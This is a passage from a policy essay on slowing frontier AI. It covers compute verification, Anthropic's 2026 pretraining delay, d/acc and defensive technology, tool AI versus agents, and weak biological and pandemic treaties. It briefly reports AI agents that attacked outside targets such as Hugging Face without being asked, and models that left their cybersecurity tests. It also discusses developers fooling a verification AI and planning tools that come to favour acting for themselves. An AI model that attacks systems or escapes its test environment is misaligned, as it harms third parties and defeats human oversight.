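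Knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. A data centre can train a new model and run a shopping assistant on the same day. To tell which it is doing, an inspector might have to see code that the developer and its government want to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreement. Both governments would first have to trust this AI, and developers would have a strong incentive to fool it.

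Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres and to stand out from civilian work. This is harder to believe now than in 2024, because companies now sell their most capable general models to the public. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years. An agreement that limits chip numbers would therefore have to tighten its limits repeatedly, and would eventually stop working.

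People inside the companies could notice things that satellites and chips cannot detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Whistleblowers could provide another check. But American evaluators at an American company cannot reassure anyone about a Chinese project, so China would have to accept something similar.

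### The slowdowns of late 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He wanted democracies to coordinate first and then seek an agreement with China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

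Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly because Anthropic was winning the commercial race.

On 30 November Amodei went further, revealing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

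The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of this delay and of a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
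| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The number of days is also only part of the delay's value, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would erase much of the American lead. Anthropic is experimenting with the 14-day waiting period, and Amodei wants a law requiring the longer one.

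Amodei still thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China refused and raced ahead, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

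Governments have taken some first steps. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposed compact doesn't list a limit on computing power or capability, so countries could sign it and continue to race. The independent checks could still give them practice in verifying one another's promises before they attempt a stricter agreement.

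## Building defensive tools first, and whether development can stop there

Governments that cannot agree to limit superintelligence can still choose which technologies to fund first. The order matters because a defence only helps if it is in place before the danger arrives. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this approach differential technological development. He argued that nobody can enforce a perfect ban on a technology that is profitable and needs no rare materials, but that people can still affect how fast technologies arrive. He therefore recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

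Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, for much the same reasons as in his 2014 book. So two people can accept differential development and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence early.

### From a research principle to d/acc

For twenty years the idea circulated mainly among people who study existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues presented it to a wider audience in *Differential technology development* (2022) and renamed it in a journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They recommend advancing three kinds of technology. A safety technology, such as code locks on nuclear weapons, changes the risky technology itself. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, reduces the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less risk.

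Anders Sandberg is cautious about how much this can achieve, noting in *Differential Technology Development* that the American military resented the code locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. But he also sees an advantage over bans. If ten funders consider a useful project and each has an independent 20 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A ban is hard to maintain for the same reason. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build something harmful, the chance that at least one will is also 89 percent.

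Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the principle into a political programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants protection that does not depend on a powerful central authority, and his examples include clean indoor air, secure software and equipment that lets people survive when supply chains fail.

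Critics replied that AI might become dangerous before anyone could build these defensive tools. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling objection to his first essay, and accepted that if AI risk is high and time is short, speeding up good technologies may not be enough. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He also doesn't want development to stop at tools for ever, and hopes people will eventually merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces.

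### When the label "defensive" fails

Sandberg's conditions for success are also reasonable tests of whether something is defensive. It should act directly on the danger, have measurable effects, be cheap enough to spread widely, and be possible to make safe. Buterin adds that it should protect people even when someone bad is in charge. The table applies these tests to several defences.

| Technology | Possible harmful use | Is it defensive? |
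|---|---|---|
| Air filters and ultraviolet lamps | Very little | Yes |
| Vaccines | Attackers could protect their own side before releasing a disease | Mostly |
| Asteroid deflection | Someone could steer an asteroid towards the Earth | Mostly, since this would take years and be easy to notice |
| Missile defence | It could make a first strike safer for the attacker | Depends on the rival's forces |
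| AI that finds software flaws | Criminals could use the flaws | Depends on who searches first |
| Universal surveillance | A ruler could make tyranny permanent | No |

In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that building asteroid deflection systems too early might be more dangerous than the asteroids.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) doubts that anyone can reliably tell which technologies are defensive. He points out that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. Experts also misjudge inventions. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that some cases are easy, particularly when the danger comes from a technology's defining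 feature. For example, physicists knew long before they built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one.

General-purpose technologies are the hardest to classify because they have too many uses for anyone to predict the balance of protective and harmful ones. By Sandberg's test, a virus-detection program is a much better candidate for deliberate acceleration than the next general-purpose model, even if the model would help detect viruses.

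Nielsen also objects that safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. He thinks the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have gained in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Steady support has helped make solar panels cheaper. Their price has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Governments could try to start a similar fall in the price of ultraviolet lamps by promising to buy them in bulk, though nobody knows whether it would be as fast.

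His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that defences may be useless if a simple "recipe for ruin" exists, like Bostrom's bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. The only protection may then be never to discover it. Speeding up defensive research does nothing to prevent that discovery and could accidentally lead to it.

### Which AI tools to speed up, and how

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from Forethought, apply the principle to AI itself. They recommend three groups of applications:

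- tools for understanding, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning;
- tools for cooperation, such as negotiation aids and systems that verify treaties;
- tools against particular risks, such as automated research on AI safety, better information security and monitoring for new pathogens.

They do not expect to speed up any important application by decades, because companies will eventually build whatever is profitable. The possible speed-up may be only weeks for popular products, but it could be many months or even years for neglected ones.

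Finishing a defence a few months sooner can matter when the defence and the danger are expected at about the same time. Suppose forecasters think either is equally likely to come first, and their estimate of the gap between them has a standard deviation of 12 months. Finishing the defence three months sooner then raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 60 percent. With a standard deviation of 36 months, the chance rises only to 53 percent. If the defence is expected two years after the danger, with a standard deviation of 12 months, finishing three months sooner raises its chance from 2 to 4 percent. Even if the defence still comes second, people are exposed for three months less.

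Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up an application, and several defences already have gaps that fit them.

Developers need training data and tests that show whether a tool works. The first test set for detecting faked satellite images has only 60 pictures, and nobody has published how often language models wrongly dismiss a suspicious genetic sequence from sewage. Filling either gap would take patient work more than new ideas. A good test also gives developers a target, ideally one they can meet by improving a model at one task without making it more capable at everything else.

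Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. A newer model may soon make scaffolding unnecessary, but it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data for later systems.

As AI does more of the research in a field, the field's progress will depend more on how much computing power it gets. Persuading an AI company to reserve computing power for vaccine design could then be as useful as hiring scientists.

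A finished tool helps nobody if hospitals or health departments don't trust it or can't use it. Better interfaces and privacy protection can lead to earlier adoption, as can advance preparation by these institutions.

Anyone with enough money or skill can start building defensive tools alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be building them. But some of these tools could cause harm. Tools that improve coordination could help a small group seize power, and a tool that lets people make binding promises would also let them make binding threats.

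The programme does not specify what happens to general AI development while the defences are being built. If developers keep advancing general AI at full speed, the defences have to be ready before it is.

### Three designs that stop short

Aguirre, Drexler and Bengio each describe a way to get much of the benefit of advanced AI without an autonomous general superintelligence. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, these are substitute technologies.

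| Proposal | What people would build | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Narrow systems, general advisers and combinations of them under human control | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability |
| Drexler's comprehensive AI services | A growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones | A single agent with its own long-term goals |
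| Bengio's Scientist AI | A system that explains data and estimates probabilities | Goals of its own and the ability to act on them |

Aguirre is the only one of the three who proposes exact legal limits. He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any system had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also limit a running system to 10²⁰ operations a second, which he equates to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies would have to report systems that reach a hundredth of either limit.

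He intends these caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence, but doubts they would prevent human-level general AI unless governments set them very low. He relies on liability and licensing to prevent that. Developers of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this liability by showing the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He would still strictly regulate some narrow systems, such as an expert AI virologist.

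Keep The Future Human proposes spending the money and talent this would free on an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. The project would develop security features for chips, mathematical proofs that an off-switch works, and tools that rewrite old software in a provably secure form. Aguirre thinks society could probably manage tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Today's best systems are considerably stronger, so governments adopting his plan now would have to decide whether to withdraw some of them or accept a higher limit.

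In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler set out his alternative, in which AI develops as a range of services, each with a limited task. One might translate, another design a chip, and others test the results. Together they could reach superhuman ability in every field, including AI research, without any one of them pursuing its own plans for the world. Drexler offered this more as a description of where AI development was heading than as a ban on general agents. He accepted that people could build agents from the same parts, so his design shows that general agents are unnecessary but does not prevent anyone from making them.

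Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data. Another would use them to answer questions, weighting each theory by how well the data support it:

P(answer) = sum over theories of [P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)]

Suppose someone asks whether an experiment could release a dangerous virus, and the system gives 90 percent weight to a theory that implies no risk and 10 percent to one that implies a 50 percent risk. It would combine the two and report a 5 percent risk, rather than relying only on the more likely theory. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that their proposed actions would cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

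### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known objection comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act for themselves will beat tools in two ways. They will be worth more to their owners, because they don't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. They will also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think learns more than one that only answers questions.

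*Tools want to become agents* discusses an AI tool that only makes plans. If someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal, it will look for the most effective use of every available resource, including itself, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. The argument could also apply to Scientist AI if a user asked which action would work best and connected its answers to software that carried them out. It applies much less to a system such as AlphaFold, which returns a protein's shape regardless of the user's goal.

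AI companies are also making agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to customer demand. It also argues that training on harder problems makes models more persistent, whether or not developers intend it. The models that left their cybersecurity tests in 2026 are an example of what such persistence can do.

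Gwern was right about the market, since general-purpose agents are now widely used. But these agents have not made specialised tools obsolete, and they often do better by using a good tool than by replacing it. The agents in the Virtual Lab used ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer to make predictions about proteins, and the best filters for telescope images are still small networks.

Autonomy also matters more when the rest of the work is fast. If people need a day to approve each new step, a vaccine project with three such steps in 100 days loses about 3 percent of its time. Under the same rule, a 90-minute cyberattack would do all its damage before a company could approve a response. Human approval therefore adds little delay to most defences against asteroids, pandemics and climate change, but causes harmful delays in computer security and missile defence. Even in those two fields, people can approve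 a narrow set of automatic responses in advance, as they do for a spam filter.

### What specialised tools take from the frontier

A second objection is that specialised tools depend on general AI, so stopping general AI development would stall them too. Some defences depend on it much more than others.

| Defence | What does the main work in 2026 | What general-purpose models add |
|---|---|---|
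| Finding asteroids | Small networks, statistics and orbital mechanics | Some help with writing software |
| Detecting new viruses | Sequence matching and fixed rules | Sorting of alerts, which cut human review by about 80 percent |
| Designing vaccines | Protein models and laboratory tests | Choosing and connecting the tools |
| Forecasting storms | Learned and physical weather models | Some help with writing software |
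| Finding software flaws | General-purpose models combined with fuzzers | Most of the advantage over fuzzing alone |

Outside computer security, general-purpose models mainly save labour, and a limit on new models would not take away the ones that already do this.

Defensive tools depend on general AI development more indirectly than directly. Protein language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers designed for translation. Google DeepMind, which aims to build general AI, made both AlphaFold and WeatherNext Cyclones. The OpenAI Foundation is paying for SecureBio's faster sewage monitoring. If general AI stopped advancing, defenders would have fewer new ideas to borrow and perhaps receive fewer donations.

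But specialised technology has also contributed to general AI. Convolutional networks were reading handwritten digits long before anyone built a large language model, and Nvidia first developed its graphics chips for video games. SecureBio's grant was $17.2 million, which is small by government standards, so a country that limited general AI could easily replace such funding. Replacing the engineers would be harder while AI companies could pay them far more, although a limit would probably make many of them available.

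Computer security would suffer most from a badly enforced limit on building stronger general models, because defenders could fall behind if only law-abiding companies stopped. If everyone stopped, attackers would no longer get stronger models either.

### Whether limits would hold

Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found that none had worked completely. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can impose the ban and enforce it. Nuclear weapons need such facilities, and few people want human cloning. Encryption met none of the three conditions, and American attempts to restrict it in the 1990s largely failed.

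Frontier AI meets the first condition for now, because training needs huge data centres, but it clearly fails the second. Aguirre's plan has some help with the third, because the few leading chip companies could build the limits into their hardware.

That advantage may not last, because more efficient methods would weaken a cap on computation as well as a limit on the number of chips. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He still thinks the years gained would be worthwhile.

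Buterin warns that most regulation is tied too closely to current technology. A 2024 California bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

His own emergency brake would put a security chip in all industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only if it received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so none of the bodies could secretly favour one country. Any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign. But the pause would also stop defensive systems that run on the same hardware, such as learned weather models. Defenders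 would need to keep essential software on ordinary processors, which is already possible for the filter at the Rubin Observatory.

### Whether a steady economy could pay

Some people would go further than limiting AI and hold the whole economy steady. The economist Herman Daly developed this idea in the 1970s. In his steady-state economy, the population and the use of materials and energy stay roughly constant, while knowledge can keep growing. Buterin objects that growth has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. A society that stopped growing might also lack the resources to protect itself.

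Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell study the link between growth and danger in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In a simple version of their model:

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume. They consume a share x of that and give up the rest for safety. The constant k sets the overall scale. A larger α means technology adds danger faster, and a larger β means sacrifices for safety work better. The table uses α = 1 and β = 2, with today's consumption and risk set to 1.

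| Technology (A) | Share consumed (x) | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A society whose technology stays the same has to give up 30 percent of its consumption to halve the risk, while one that doubles its technology can halve the risk and still consume as much as before. This works only if β is larger than α, because at constant consumption the risk is proportional to A^(α−β), where A is the level of technology. Nobody has measured α or β.

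Aschenbrenner and Trammell also expect richer people to choose more safety, since an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period. If a society spends 50 years at a level of technology with a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is about 5 percent. Spending 25 years there instead would halve it.

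This is a good argument against stopping forever at a dangerous level of technology, but a poor one for racing to superintelligence. Moving faster reduces state risks, but it may increase a transition risk such as launching a superintelligence. The favourable result also depends on somebody spending the new wealth on safety, which competing companies and governments may not do.

A steady economy could afford the defences themselves. The estimates below are rough, and those for clean air, the number of sewage sites and asteroid defence are only assumptions.

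| Defence | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Clean indoor air, at $50 for each of 8 billion people | $400 billion |
| A year's extra grain, bought over ten years | $30 billion |
| Sewage sequencing at 1,000 sites, at $5 million each | $5 billion |
| Telescopes and spacecraft for asteroid defence | $1 billion |
| CEPI's new strategy, spread over five years | $0.7 billion |

The total is about $437 billion, less than half of 1 percent of the world's yearly output of over $100 trillion. An economy growing at 3 percent a year could cover this with about two months of growth, and nobody would have to consume less than before. In an economy that isn't growing, the money would have to come from other uses, so the same sum would be politically harder to raise.

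Spending a fixed amount on protection would not be enough in the long run, because even a low yearly risk adds up if it never falls. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and research lowered it by 2 percent of its current value each year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 5 percent. Lasting safety therefore requires knowledge about defence to keep growing, whether or not the economy grows.

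A steady society could manage this for a long time by moving researchers into defence from other fields. If 1 percent of researchers work on defence today, their number could double five times and still be less than a third of the total. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. Specialised AI and existing general-purpose models could offset some of that decline by helping each researcher do more.

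Rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle to stopping development than cost. Buterin argues that a world without progress is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. If one country's economy stayed the same size while a rival's grew by 3 percent a year, the rival's would double in about 24 years, and it could build a much larger army. The first country could still afford air filters, grain and telescopes, but it would face growing pressure to spend the money on weapons.

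## Whether institutions, not capability, are what is missing

A country that can afford air filters but feels forced to buy weapons needs an agreement with its rival more than it needs better technology. Most of the seven cases examined so far involve similar obstacles. The table gives the lowest level of AI sufficient for each stage of protection. "None" means that ordinary software and instruments are enough, and "general" means a general-purpose model under human direction.

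| Case | Notice | Understand | Design a response | Build and deploy | Decide together | What now holds things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Specialised | None | None | None | None | Late funding for telescopes, and no spacecraft ready for a late-found comet |
| New pathogens | None | None, but general saves labour | See next row | None | None | Slow laboratory work, and no agreed plan for what follows an alarm |
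| Vaccines and treatments | See previous row | Specialised | Specialised | None | None | Human trials, factories and money |
| Extreme weather and climate | Specialised | Specialised | None | None | None | Cutting emissions, and agreeing who may cool the planet |
| Nuclear arms control | Specialised | Specialised | None | None | None | Governments' willingness to accept limits and inspections |
| Mass-casualty attacks | Specialised | None, but general saves labour | None | None | None | Patchy screening of DNA orders, and no reliable way to read intentions |
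| Computer security | General | General | General | None | None | Slow installation of fixes, especially on old equipment |

General-purpose models are the main tool only in computer security. Some obstacles in the last column are physical, such as the weeks an immune system needs to respond to a vaccine. Most of the others are decisions that somebody has yet to make or pay for. The table has no row for unforeseen hazards, where the case for a faster problem-solver is stronger.

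### A tenfold rise in capability

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity's power to destroy itself has grown faster than its wisdom. In his view, existential security depends largely on better institutions. Protection from existential risk is a global public good, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others.

One way to test this is to ask what would improve if AI became ten times as capable while institutions stayed the same. Suppose "ten times as capable" means that all the thinking takes a tenth of the time. If thinking makes up a share f of a project, then:

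new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/10

Designing Moderna's Covid vaccine took 2 of the 342 days to authorisation, so doing it ten times faster would have saved less than two days. If we also count the regulatory review and all the preparation for the first trial as thinking, a tenfold speed-up would have saved 75 days. Earlier approval of a similar vaccine could have saved more time without better AI, because it might have made the large trial unnecessary.

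In biology, technical capability has grown much faster than international institutions for controlling disease have changed. America's National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Cheap sequencing helped scientists identify the Covid virus and design vaccines quickly, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. But no routine sequencing programme caught the virus early, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

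So Ord's thesis is too strong if it means that capability does little without better institutions. Capability saved millions of lives by improving the work that scientists and companies could do on their own, but it did much less for the stages that needed governments to prepare or share.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It had 187 member states in September 2024, according to the introductory guide *Biological Weapons Convention*, and an annual budget of just over $2.1 million, or about $11,000 per member. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban spends roughly 40 times as much. Wiblin and colleagues cite Ord's observation that the biological convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. At the convention's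 December 2025 meeting, five officers and an intern served as the secretariat, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*.

The Meeting of States Parties was due to last three days. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that it closed on the first day after Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years.

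The convention also has no formal way to check that countries comply. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the proposed inspections would not catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022, which has been discussing verification and six other topics. It decides by consensus, so any country can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, but that no country is bound by any of it unless delegates agree on all of it. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

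Export controls are among the hardest remaining issues. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. The United States has also questioned whether verification should be legally binding. Even success in December would mostly lead to more talks on verification, and inspectors would still be a long way off. An Italian ambassador warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

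The delegates disagree about what they are willing to accept, and having a language model draft the missing 6.5 percent overnight would not resolve that. Part of the problem is technical, though, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, and inspectors need a way to tell them apart without learning trade secrets. A reliable method might have weakened the American objection in 2001, much as better seismology might have helped the test-ban talks of 1963.

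The convention's ban has probably been useful even without inspectors. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit.

### The pandemic treaty nobody can sign

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. Moon explains in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* that countries still cannot sign it because they have not finished an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop using this material.

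Pandemic treaty negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves up to another year. According to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026), the main dispute is over whether countries should be guaranteed a share of whatever comes from their data. Several countries, especially in Africa, want this guarantee, but European countries with large drug industries warn that compulsory sharing could hold back research.

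The disagreement extends to the design of the system. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals from July. Under the African proposal, countries would keep control of the samples and raw data they provide. The European Union's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules. Both include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample and its genetic data. They differ over who controls access and when a user starts to owe something in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that countries were still negotiating the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September.

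The ninth round of talks, in November, made substantial progress but ended without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that negotiators plan more rounds in January, February and March. Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, told AFP in May that this could be two to three years away. By then, nearly a decade could have passed since Covid began.

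The treaty could still disappoint after it takes effect. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in the final negotiations.

### Smallpox, malaria and the ozone layer

If institutions are the main obstacle, a technical advance should often have little effect until somebody organises its use. Smallpox partly fits this. Liquid vaccine spoiled quickly in tropical heat, but in the early 1950s Leslie Collier in London developed a freeze-dried form that lasted for months without refrigeration. In 1953 WHO's members rejected a proposal for a worldwide campaign. They adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but gave it little money. In 1966 they approved a special budget of about $2.4 million a year by two votes.

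The enlarged campaign began in 1967, when smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. It soon adopted the bifurcated needle, a small fork that holds a drop of vaccine between its prongs. The needle made the vaccine go about four times as far, and villagers could quickly learn to use it. Health workers also searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient, which was faster than trying to reach everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. About fifteen years passed between the development of the dried vaccine and a properly funded campaign, which then took only ten years to end the disease.

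Malaria is a counterexample. WHO began a much more expensive eradication campaign in 1955, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT and malaria parasites became resistant to drugs. WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. Weak health services and falling funds contributed to the failure, but good organisation could not make up for the lack of an equivalent to the smallpox vaccine.

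Regulation did much to create the technology needed to protect the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when stricter rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol created that market in 1987. Competing companies then shared the work of testing new chemicals for toxicity, and electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with other solvents or skip the cleaning. The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals. By 1992 substitutes had advanced so far that governments agreed to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996.

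The chemists' task was easier than inventing a malaria vaccine, since they already knew of several promising compounds. Their early work also made it easier for governments to sign the treaty. Technology and institutions therefore helped each other. An AI that found cheap substitutes for a dangerous product could likewise make a treaty more likely.

### How quickly people adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that how quickly AI affects the world depends more on adoption than on capability. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings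 and reorganise the work.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. A hospital that takes its time testing such tools may be acting sensibly.

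Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI, all of which would help however AI develops. They also repeat an old complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

Their account fits vaccines and hospital computers well, but it fits attackers less well, as the rapid rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 showed. Slow adoption can therefore leave defenders further behind, which is a reason to prepare institutions early. Their account also treats the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, so it will not persuade someone who expects a superintelligence to run its own laboratories and factories.

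### AI as a mediator

Perhaps better AI could also help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
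2. A language model wrote several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement.
5. The system wrote revised versions and the members chose one.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system could outperform a professional mediator. The participants also had no power over the policies, and nobody had to bear the consequences of what the group agreed.

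Organisers have since used AI in larger consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted more than a million times on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future. Google's software sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had at least 80 percent support. Such results can show politicians where people already agree, but it is easier to support an idea such as a new park when the vote doesn't include paying for it through taxes.

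Negotiation is closer to what treaties need. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, and finished in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. Vaccaro and colleagues later ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators did better overall, but dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share for themselves, so a government might well prefer them.

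None of this needed superintelligence. The Habermas Machine used a language model from 2022, and Cicero could only play Diplomacy. Current general-purpose models can summarise hundreds of pages of positions and suggest compromises, which could help small delegations most. At the August talks on biological weapons, some countries had only one person available and could not follow all the parallel meetings.

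### What a perfect mediator could not do

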